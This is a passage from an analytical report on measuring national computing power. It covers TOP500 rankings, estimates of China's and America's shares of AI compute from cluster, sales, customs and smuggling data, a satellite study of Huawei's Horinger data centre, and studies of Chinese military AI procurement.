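In November 2025, the last edition before LineShine, the list's total was 14.99 exaflop/s. Dongarra's first three machines have a combined speed of roughly 4.5 exaflop/s. If China had submitted them, they would have made up about 23% of the new total (4.5 ÷ 19.49), and the fourth machine would have raised this to about 30%. Adding the first three would also have cut a 48% share, which the United States held in June 2025, to about 37%. These shares would have changed even though neither country's stock of chips had. Dongarra's speeds are an expert's estimates, not verified results, but the effect would be large unless they were far too high.

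### LineShine

LineShine is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, one of the seven organisations that the US restricted in 2021. It runs entirely on CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, while most of the other leading machines also use accelerators, which are chips specialised for large numbers of similar calculations. Its LX2 processor is a custom Chinese design with 304 cores, and the machine's total core count implies that it has about 45,000 of them. The connections between the processors are also Chinese.

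El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced, does better on HPL-MxP, a mixed-precision test. The machine solves equations as in Linpack, but it can do most of the arithmetic with fewer bits. It then corrects the rough answer in repeated steps until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one. Chips with fast low-precision circuits, which AI also relies on, gain the most.

| | LineShine | El Capitan |
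|---|---|---|
| Processors | Chinese CPUs | AMD chips that combine CPU and accelerator |
| Linpack, 64-bit | 2.198 exaflop/s | 1.809 exaflop/s |
| HPL-MxP, mixed precision | 7.92 exaflop/s | 16.7 exaflop/s |
| Share of theoretical 64-bit peak reached on Linpack | 80% | 64% |
| Power | 42.2 megawatts | 29.7 megawatts |

LineShine is 22% faster than El Capitan on Linpack, but El Capitan is more than twice as fast on HPL-MxP, where LineShine comes fourth. In TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), LineShine's HPL-MxP score is 3.6 times its Linpack score, while the ratio is 24.4 for CHIE-4, a machine that the Japanese company SoftBank built for AI with Nvidia chips. LineShine is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on Linpack, but its lead shrinks to 2.4 times on HPL-MxP, which allows lower precision. HPL-MxP isn't an AI test, since it still requires a 64-bit final answer, but it is closer than Linpack to the arithmetic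 that AI uses.

Experts quoted by The Express Tribune said that LineShine's ranking might reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its position in AI. Tom's Hardware argued that LineShine and machines with AMD's accelerators aren't competing for the same work. But LineShine also came first on HPCG, a test that resembles real scientific programs more closely than Linpack does, with 22.0 petaflop/s to El Capitan's 17.4. A country that can design the processors and connections for such a machine has real capacity, but mainly for scientific computing.

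A single submission, LineShine, also changed China's apparent position. It accounted for 11.7% of the performance on the June 2026 list and more than half of the list's growth since November 2025. In the same edition, China fell behind Japan and Germany in number of systems. China therefore appeared to be fading by system count, even though its first-place ranking suggested that it had overtaken the United States.

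### The November 2026 edition

Only 27 of the 500 systems were new in November 2026, the lowest number ever by a wide margin, according to TOP500 (2026). The top ten didn't change, and there was no other big Chinese system. Total performance rose 4.4% in six months to 19.57 exaflop/s, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). The fastest new system was South Korea's HANGANG, at 342.6 petaflop/s.

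One of the newcomers was a cloud platform from China Telecom, a Chinese state-owned company. Its processors come from Hygon and its accelerators from MetaX, both also Chinese companies. Like LineShine, it uses domestic hardware, so China may be submitting machines that advertise its chip industry and keeping others back, though two cases are too few to be sure.

China's total still fell from 30 to 18, so at least 13 of the 27 systems that dropped out were Chinese. Its machines from the boom years were among the slowest on the list, and they were the first to drop off as the entry threshold rose.

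Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributes the record low to AI data centres, which are taking up new hardware while traditional supercomputers become a lower priority. The list therefore has a second gap, AI data centres, which would remain even if China submitted all its systems.

### The clusters that companies don't submit

Most of the largest commercial AI clusters have never appeared on the TOP500. A prominent exception is Eagle, which Microsoft submitted from its Azure cloud in November 2023. It ranked third with 561.2 petaflop/s from 14,400 Nvidia H100 chips. It still ranked seventh in 2026 with the same score, although companies had built far larger clusters by then.

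One of these is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. By early 2025 it had about 200,000 Nvidia chips, H100s and a later version with the same rated speed, and xAI has expanded it since. El Capitan has about 45,000 AMD MI300A chips, each rated at almost exactly the same speed as an H100 at 8 bits. At that precision, Colossus in early 2025 already had more than four times El Capitan's peak speed. Real programs run slower than peak on both machines, but ordinary differences in efficiency wouldn't close the gap.

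Colossus would probably have led at 64 bits as well. Eagle's score works out to 39 trillion operations per second per H100. At that rate, 200,000 chips would reach 7.8 exaflop/s, more than the list's five exascale machines combined. That is probably an overestimate, because very large clusters usually get less out of each chip, but even at half Eagle's efficiency Colossus would have easily beaten LineShine. If Colossus were added to the November 2026 list at 7.8 exaflop/s, it would make up 28% of the new total, and LineShine's share would fall from 11% to 8%.

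Companies have several reasons not to submit their machines to the TOP500, starting with cost. At $2 per chip per hour, 200,000 chips would rent for almost $10 million a day, and preparing a good Linpack run on a machine that size can take days. The result is also of little use to companies that bought their chips for low-precision work, because Linpack rewards 64-bit speed. SoftBank's CHIE-4 ranks 21st on Linpack and seventh on HPL-MxP, so the TOP500 would understate how well a machine with similar chips performs at low precision.

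Companies may also stay off the list for secrecy, because a submission would show competitors how many chips a company has in one place and how it connects them. A Chinese company using smuggled chips would also be publicly admitting that it had them. Laboratories can use a high rank to justify a public budget, and Microsoft could use Eagle to persuade scientists that a rented cloud can do a supercomputer's work, but AI companies advertise with their models instead.

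Some public institutions also decline to take part. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) reports that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois and China's national laboratories boycott the list. Many operators run Linpack to check that a new machine works but don't submit the result.

The TOP500 list understates China's scientific computing because it omits the country's exascale machines, and it understates American AI compute because it omits American AI clusters. These errors don't cancel in a comparison of the two countries, because they concern different kinds of computing and Chinese companies also leave out their AI clusters.

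### What the list can still measure

The TOP500 is still useful despite these gaps. Each score comes from a defined test with a built-in check on the answer, which many other indicators that governments rely on lack. The organisers have also used Linpack for more than 30 years, so scores from 1993 and 2026 measure the same kind of calculation. Few public records of computing power go back that far with so little change in method.

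The list works best for comparing public scientific computing in countries whose institutions submit routinely. According to the Institute of Physics Belgrade, it now includes all the operational supercomputers of EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, so comparing European public machines is much safer than comparing China with the United States. Even within Europe, a machine's owner matters. Italy had two of the eight fastest machines in June 2026, but both belong to the energy company Eni, so they are weak evidence about Italian AI.

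Secret work doesn't always keep a machine off the list either. El Capitan serves the US nuclear weapons programme and much of its work is classified, yet its number of cores, power use and chip supplier are public. Its predecessor, Sierra, was also classified, and CDRinfo describes another listed machine, Lassen, as Sierra's unclassified counterpart. The weapons laboratory that runs them publicises the computers but keeps its calculations secret. But an intelligence agency that wants to hide a computer can choose not to submit it, so the list can't be used to put an upper limit on a country's classified computing.

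## Counting AI chips and clusters that are on no list

To estimate the AI compute that owners never submit to a ranking, analysts mainly collect public reports of clusters, assign chip makers' sales to buyers, or follow chips through customs records. China's share of the world's AI compute is 15% according to the cluster reports, just over 5% according to the sales data and about 10% according to the customs data. Smuggled chips and different counting rules explain most of the disagreement. After adjusting for both, the estimates range from about 7% to 13% for compute inside China, and are higher if chips that Chinese companies rent abroad count as Chinese.

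### Clusters from public reports

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled the dataset behind the 5-to-1 American lead mentioned earlier. They searched for company announcements, took systems with many AI chips from the TOP500, and added clusters that developers had used to train notable models. This gave them 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025. For each system, they looked up the number and type of chips, the owner and the location, then multiplied the number of chips by the chip's rated speed.

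To qualify, a cluster had to be at least 1% as fast as the fastest AI cluster running when it opened. The fastest in March 2025 was Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a cluster opening that month needed the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s.

The size of the American lead in this dataset depends on the numerical precision at which chip speed is measured. At 16 bits, the American clusters have a combined speed of 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and the Chinese ones 1.9 × 10²⁰, a ratio of 4.8 to 1. In H100-equivalents, which are based on the lowest precision each chip supports (8 bits for most recent Nvidia chips), the totals are 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of 7.7 to 1. Dropping from 16 bits to 8 raises the rated speed of the American clusters by about 85% but that of the Chinese clusters by only about 15%, so many of the Chinese chips probably gain no speed at the lower precision.

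Pilz and colleagues estimated the coverage of their list by comparing it with outside figures for chip production and sales. The listed clusters contained about 10% of the relevant AI chips made in 2023 and 2024, and about 15% of the chips that the largest companies held at the start of 2025. Coverage was better for the machines that matter most to frontier capability, as the list included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs.

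Later data support the estimate. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI calculates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That implies roughly 8 million in March 2025. The American, Chinese and European Union clusters on the list add up to 1.01 million, or about 12% of that total.

The list's coverage varied a lot between owners. It captured about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's. It also missed much of Google's, because Google uses most of its own chips (TPUs) internally and seldom publicises where they are. Public machines were overrepresented because governments disclose more than companies do.

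The Federal Reserve (2026) used the dataset but treated its Chinese totals as lower bounds, because they included only verified systems. It also left China out of its chart of planned clusters because it lacked information. Pilz and colleagues were more confident. They thought Chinese owners might have become more secretive but judged that this had not reduced the dataset's coverage, and they checked the country shares against other data.

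Pilz and colleagues included Sunway OceanLight, an exascale machine that China kept off the TOP500, though they weren't sure it used AI chips. Its more than 100,000 processors work mainly as ordinary CPUs but can also do 16-bit calculations. China's share of their dataset rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rise was real or came from gaps in their data.

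The 1% rule may also have left out more of China's compute than America's. The fastest cluster was usually American, and China's largest sites are small by comparison, so Chinese clusters were more likely to fall below the threshold.

When a list is this incomplete, one discovery can change a country's total substantially. If Pilz and colleagues had found one more Chinese cluster the size of Colossus, China's total would have risen from 110,000 H100-equivalents to 310,000, and the American lead would have fallen from 7.7 to 1 to 2.7 to 1. Smaller totals are even more sensitive. The European Union's was 50,000, so one undiscovered cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents would have doubled it. Epoch AI, which maintained the dataset, has since retired it and now publishes estimates of chip sales, owners and imports.

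### Chip sales assigned to owners

Counting chips as they ship avoids the need to find each cluster. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) describes a dataset that tracks shipments from the main chip designers, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. These companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI infers them from financial reports and analysts' estimates (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed gives the world total for computing power.

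Epoch AI then divides the chips among buyers, using company disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own work on large data centres. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies, and their share had fallen over time.

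These shares are imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range spans 1.4 million, more than the entire recorded Chinese stock. The Chinese category includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, so it leaves out smaller Chinese makers such as MetaX. Companies can also buy chips months before switching them on. If the usual delay is four months and the total grows 3.3 times a year, about a third of the chips sold are not yet running. This would distort the comparison only if the delay differed between countries.

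The date of each count also matters. A total that grows 3.3-fold a year grows about 1.8-fold in six months, so dividing China's chips at the end of 2025 by the world total in mid-2026 would understate China's share by nearly half.

### Customs records

何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that Taiwanese factories package almost all advanced AI chips, so analysts can track them from a single point. In October 2026, Epoch AI published estimates that combine customs records from many countries with data on domestic production. By these estimates, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

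The remaining 18% is spread across every other country and includes chips in places such as Malaysia that Chinese companies may be using. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but 10% by computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

The United States has 72% of compute and five American firms own 71%, but the two figures are close by coincidence. The five firms have data centres in many countries, and other companies own many of the chips in the United States.

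Anyone using customs data has to follow servers as well as loose chips. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chips to meet its needs, but the country reports only 3% of world chip imports. Many of the missing chips arrive inside finished equipment, which customs officers record as computers or phones. AEI also notes that United Nations data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so a chip that goes from one to the other counts as an export.

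*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong. Beijing had let some H200s into mainland China but had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so a policy change in Beijing could move about 600,000 H100-equivalents into mainland China without any new sales.

Customs records can also help find smuggling, because the exporting and importing countries each record legal shipments. Economists call these paired records mirror trade data. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

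Smuggling could produce this pattern. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, but the exporter in Malaysia has a strong reason to give a false destination or description.

But the gap could have innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they expect the goods to go. If a trader in Singapore buys Malaysian servers and sells them on to a Chinese company, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore and China an import from Malaysia. Freight and insurance also make import values slightly higher than export values, but not by enough to explain a sixfold gap. The figures also cover servers in general, many of which contain no restricted chips. Juniewicz describes the data only as consistent with smuggling.

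If the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the price per unit of computing power in the largest American smuggling case. Researchers' smuggling estimates from court cases may already include some of those chips, so the two figures can't simply be added.

### How many chips smugglers carried

The estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents comes from two calculations that should give the same answer. One counts chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other counts chips on sale in China.

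Epoch AI gathered every public allegation of chips leaving the supply chain from indictments and news reports, and the total came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 newer chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

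Turning allegations into an estimate takes two more numbers:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

If half of the alleged compute reached China, the total smuggled into the country would be 1.4 million H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 10%, 564,000 at 25%, and 176,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's simulation, which treats each case separately, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, and Epoch AI chose its median of about 25% partly by looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud.

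The calculation for chips on sale multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median result was 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then averaged these simulations with the ones based on allegations, giving the allegations more weight, and got 660,000. Averaging narrowed the range, which is justified only if the errors in the two calculations are largely independent.

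Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. ChinaTalk started from a 2024 figure by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI took much of its sales calculation from the same CNAS study. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers or the size of their orders, all the estimates will share some of that error.

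Readers also need to check whether an estimate counts chips or computing power. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips. Epoch AI counts 466,000, which it converts to about 660,000 H100-equivalents because many are newer and faster than the H100. The two chip counts are consistent, although the 660,000 figure looks much larger.

Physical records give only a minimum count. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit networks, counted only the chips named in six months of government records. It concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

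### Reconciling the shares

The example in the table shows how far smuggling closes the gap between 5% and 10%. The calculation requires a world total in H100-equivalents, and sources imply different totals. Epoch AI estimates that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are roughly a quarter of the total, which implies about 20 million at the end of 2025. An earlier release, in January 2026, put the total at over 15 million. The table uses 20 million and, as a lower alternative, 17 million.

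The example makes three more assumptions:

- Chinese companies' recorded purchases are 5.25% of the total, since Epoch AI describes the share as just over 5%.
- Smuggled chips are already in the world total, because somebody bought them legally before they were diverted. Adding them to China's stock therefore doesn't change the total.
- None of the smuggled chips are in the recorded Chinese purchases.

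| | World total of 20 million | World total of 17 million |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded purchases only | 1.05 million (5%) | 0.89 million (5%) |
| With the low smuggling estimate, 0.29 million | 1.34 million (7%) | 1.18 million (7%) |
| With the median estimate, 0.66 million | 1.71 million (9%) | 1.55 million (9%) |
| With the high estimate, 1.6 million | 2.65 million (13%) | 2.49 million (15%) |

The choice of world total makes little difference except at the top of the range. With the median smuggling estimate, China's share rises from 5% to about 9%, close to the 10% from customs records.

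The last percentage point has several possible causes. Smaller Chinese chip makers are missing from the sales data, the customs figures run into 2026, and some chips inside China may belong to foreign companies. The recorded purchases may also be too low. Epoch AI says the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents allegedly smuggled into China equal about a quarter of what the country bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal stock of about 1.2 million instead of 1.05 million.

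The American share also depends on whether chips are counted by owner or by location. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post that uses Epoch AI's data, estimates that the main American cloud providers own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, or 80%. Customs records indicate that 72% of the total is in the United States. If both figures are right, American companies keep at least 8% of the world's AI compute in other countries. The American lead over China is therefore about 15 to 1 by recorded ownership, 9 to 1 once smuggled chips count as Chinese, and 7 to 1 by location.

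The cluster list's ratio in H100-equivalents, 7.7 to 1, is close to the 7 to 1 from customs records, so the list probably covered the two countries more equally than its critics could have assumed in 2025. The match is partly luck, since one missing cluster would have changed the result and the customs figures cover a later period.

An official Chinese figure fits the same range. China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* finds that a total from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is more than six times the TOP500 total, which it puts at roughly 300 exaflop/s. It argues that Western estimates have missed a lot of Chinese compute. But the TOP500 total was only 19.57 exaflop/s in November 2026, measured at 64-bit precision.

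The ministry's total works out to a little over 1,800 exaflop/s. Chinese agencies usually state AI compute at 16-bit precision, at which an H100 performs about a thousandth of an exaflop/s. On that basis, the ministry's total equals roughly 1.8 million H100s, the same as ChinaTalk's estimate for the country, so it supports the Western estimates.

Estimating compute from demand is much harder. In a separate analysis, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese users need about 50,000 H100-equivalents for companies' use of AI, 30,000 for recommendation systems such as Douyin's, and 45,000 for government surveillance, military-related and industrial uses. These total 125,000, about 7% of the 1.8 million. Training, chatbots and other services would have to use the rest, unless much of it stands idle. The figures are educated guesses, and ChinaTalk describes the surveillance and military uses as the hardest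 to estimate.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Satellite images let analysts check individual sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They began with the cooling equipment, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The number and size of the cooling towers on a roof therefore show roughly how much power the building can handle.

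The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern buildings have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't hold powerful AI chips and excluded them. The other two zones have four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computer equipment. Three of these appeared to be running, because the images showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower and the coloured streaks that moving fan blades produce. The fourth should open in December 2026.

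The images can't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales to calculate how many chips the company could have installed, allowing four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, they also assumed that about 76% of the racks are occupied, a rate reported for the wider Horinger area.

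Their result would mean that Horinger used about 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026. Cottier and Bye treat this share as a sign that the estimate is plausible, but it isn't an independent check, because the estimated number of chips at the site already depends on the sales figures. An error in those figures would affect both sides of the comparison.

A rough estimate of Horinger's size is enough for a comparison with the United States. Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's computing power. Even at the top of its estimated range, Horinger would have about an eighth as much. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about as many as all Chinese companies combined had legally bought by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's current total.

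But a site like this is poor evidence of the national total. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Three sites of this size would hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents, at most an eighth of the country's stock. The rest must be in smaller or unidentified data centres, so a satellite survey of the largest sites would miss most of China's compute.

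### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

Customs records count chips by location, so they miss chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build models on Nvidia servers there and bring the models back to China.

Cloud rentals are a much larger gap, and public figures leave their size very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure, 45% of the world total, is what could be left after American laboratories' rentals. Chinese companies can't plausibly be using nearly all of that, since cloud providers have many other customers. ChinaTalk's range of 600,000 to 1.8 million is more realistic, but it also depends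 on judgement.

The DayOne campus in Johor alone has about seven times Horinger's computing power. A Chinese company that rented all of it would have far more compute there than at any known site in China.

### Rated speed and real speed

All these totals use rated speed, but real programs reach a smaller share of that speed on some chips than on others. At 8-bit precision, Huawei's 910C is rated at about 0.76 times the speed of an H100 and Nvidia's B200 at about 2.5 times, so the B200's rated speed is about 3.3 times the 910C's.

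The gap is smaller in memory speed. A chip running a large model spends much of its time moving data between its memory and its processors, and Nvidia's B200 can do this less than twice as fast as Huawei's 910C, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Software probably widens the gap again. Nvidia's tools are more mature, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, note that software determines how much of a chip's speed its users get.

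Epoch AI has begun to measure chips in a way that accounts for memory and the connections between them. According to its *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by this measure, while rated computing power grew 2.6 times. A country that buys the newest chips would therefore gain more capacity than its H100-equivalents show.

The choice of measure affects China's share of the total less than uncertainty about smuggling. If half of China's recorded 1.05 million H100-equivalents are Huawei chips, and each delivers 40% less than its rating compared with an Nvidia chip, China's total would fall by about 210,000 H100-equivalents, or one percentage point of the world total. The smuggling estimate ranges over more than six points.

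The choice matters more for Huawei's future. Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, which its chips need to run fast. Epoch AI expects this shortage to ease by 2028, but says Nvidia's advantage in speed per chip will then matter more.

### The range for China

China's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 depends mostly on whether smuggled and rented chips count. The figures below use a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, and the last row adds ChinaTalk's estimates of rented chips.

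| What counts as Chinese | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded purchases by Chinese companies | | Just over 5% | |
| Those purchases plus smuggled chips | 7% | 9% | 13% |
| Both of these plus chips rented abroad | 10% | 14% | 22% |

The highest and lowest totals are less likely than they look, because smuggling and rentals would both have to be at the same end of their ranges. Renting chips may also reduce the need to smuggle them. The central figures for smuggled and rented chips are far from certain, since they depend on a detection rate that nobody has measured and on rental records that cloud companies keep private.

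The United States leads at every point in the table. If Chinese companies rent 1.8 million H100-equivalents, all from American cloud providers, and the highest smuggling estimate is right, Chinese companies could use about 4.5 million. The American providers would have 14.2 million left, about three times as much. Some of that capacity serves customers in other countries, so American companies' lead in the capacity they use would be smaller. At the low end of both the rental and smuggling ranges, the lead is about eight to one.

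Chips in a classified programme would appear in the world total, since a manufacturer has to produce them, but they would be attributed to another owner or to none. Cloud companies' customer records would narrow the range of estimates for China more than any new satellite images.

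## Military AI seen through procurement records

Classified AI work is missing from every public indicator. But armies buy much of their equipment from companies, and China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises many of its purchases online. Purchases are evidence of AI's diffusion within the armed forces. The best-known studies of the PLA's notices are a series by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They give a good idea of what the PLA wants from AI and who supplies it, but not of how much it spends, and its largest secret projects don't appear in them.

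### What the notices contain

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between April and November 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public announcements of equipment contracts. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 keywords, including the Chinese for "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. They then read the matches and dropped 180 that had no clear link to AI, leaving 343 AI contracts, or 1.9% of the public ones.

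Just over a third of the 343 contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information and electronic warfare. Only 15 were for command and control, although Chinese strategists expect AI to transform it. The researchers think the PLA keeps its main projects in that field secret. Most contracts were small. The 205 that listed a price averaged $240,000, ranging from $1,300 for an alarm detection system to $3 million for software that manages drone data.

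The 2025 successor, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou), concentrates on suppliers. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. The researchers collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024 and sorted them twice, once by keywords and once with an OpenAI language model. A person decided the cases where the two results differed.

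The researchers found 1,560 contract winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But state-owned companies won much more money, $242.9 million compared with $100.8 million, because their average contract was over four times as large. Private suppliers therefore look more important by number of contracts than by value. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation, won the most contracts, with 92, followed by the state electronics group CETC, with 90. The researchers relied on what companies disclosed about their owners, and they expect that many of the 243 have hidden or informal ties to the state.

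A third study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. These requests show what the PLA asked for, not necessarily what it bought. PLA units wanted software to advise commanders, sensors to find American ships and submarines, and tools for making and detecting deepfakes. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for trials. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system and could not tell which proposals led to working products.

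### The $1.6 billion estimate

Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They started from China's official 2021 defence budget of $209 billion and assumed that equipment took 41% of it, as in 2017, the last year with detailed figures. They then applied AI's share of the public contracts:

AI spending = equipment budget × AI share of contracts = $86 billion × 1.9% ≈ $1.6 billion

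CSET describes its estimate of military AI spending as a minimum, but the procurement records support a much lower one. The 205 contracts with prices add up to $49 million. If the other 138 had the same average price, all 343 would come to about $82 million over eight months, or roughly $125 million a year. CSET's estimate is 13 times that because it assumes AI's share of the whole equipment budget, including warships and secret projects, is the same as its share of small public contracts.

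That share is also based on the number of contracts rather than their value, so the $1,300 alarm system counts as much as the $3 million drone software. The method overstates AI spending if AI contracts are smaller than the average equipment contract, but it could understate that spending if the most expensive AI projects are secret, as the researchers believe.

The estimate also depends on which contracts are counted. Among those awarded by the PLA's five service branches, AI's share was 5%, which would imply $4.3 billion. Excluding the vehicles, whose "intelligence" the researchers often couldn't verify, lowers the overall share to 1.2% and the estimate to about $1.0 billion. The $1.6 billion figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude guess.

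### What the records leave out

The PLA had marked a quarter of the 66,207 notices as confidential or secret, and Fedasiuk and colleagues searched only public contracts for AI. About 52% of the notices setting out a requirement were classified, compared with 12% of those announcing a winner. Possible explanations are that the PLA often doesn't announce who won secret work and that it buys routine goods without first publishing a requirement. The dataset contains no notices marked top secret, a higher level of classification in China.

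Probasco and colleagues quote from the requests but don't cite individual documents, partly because these are no longer online, so outsiders can't check the quotations. The data behind the 2021 study are easier to check because CSET published them. Deletions could also mislead researchers who collect records later, since they would find fewer notices for earlier years and might infer growth that didn't occur. McFaul and colleagues were missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so they compared only May to December of each year. AI notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249 between those periods, or 20%. The study reports 16%, which doesn't match its own counts.

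Labels are unreliable too. In 2020 a third of the keyword matches were not about AI. The 2025 study used a broad definition that covers data collection and processing, and its keywords include "data", "software" and "server". Labels can also hide AI hardware. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 procurement records and found that sellers often disguised American AI chips inside servers described as Chinese.

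The number of AI-related procurement records found can depend more on the search terms than on anything the PLA does. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by Datenna, a company that sells data on China, used only two keywords, "smart" and "intelligence".

| Study | Records | How it identified AI | AI-related records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | 18,354 public contracts, 2020 | 14 keywords, then reading | 343 |
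| McFaul and colleagues | Contract awards, 2023–24 | Hundreds of keywords and a language model | 2,857 |
| Probasco and colleagues | Requests for proposals, 2023–24 | Hundreds of keywords and a language model | Over 9,000 |
| Datenna | Over 850,000 records since 2020 | Two keywords | 1,617 |

Datenna's matches are 0.2% of its records, about a tenth of the share in the 2021 study. McFaul and colleagues, however, found more than three times as many AI contracts in eight months of 2024 as Fedasiuk and colleagues found in eight months of 2020. The Chinese military probably bought more AI in 2024 than in 2020, but the change in method makes it impossible to tell how much more.

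### The American evidence

The United States, unlike China, publishes a defence budget broken down by programme. Fedasiuk and colleagues cite analyses that found $800 million to $1.3 billion in US military funding for AI in 2020, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. They estimate Chinese spending at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion and conclude that the two militaries spent about the same. According to CSET's summary, a South China Morning Post article reported that China could be spending more than the United States.

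The Chinese figure is higher only if the American one excludes autonomous systems. The Chinese estimate includes drones, so the comparable American figure is the sum of both lines, $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. The low end of the Chinese range is an estimate of equipment purchases in 2020, whereas the high end is an upper bound on military AI research spending in 2018.

American budget lines have since grown. The Department of Defense's request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. Actual spending may differ from the request, and the department can relabel existing programmes as autonomy, just as a Chinese supplier can label an alarm "intelligent".

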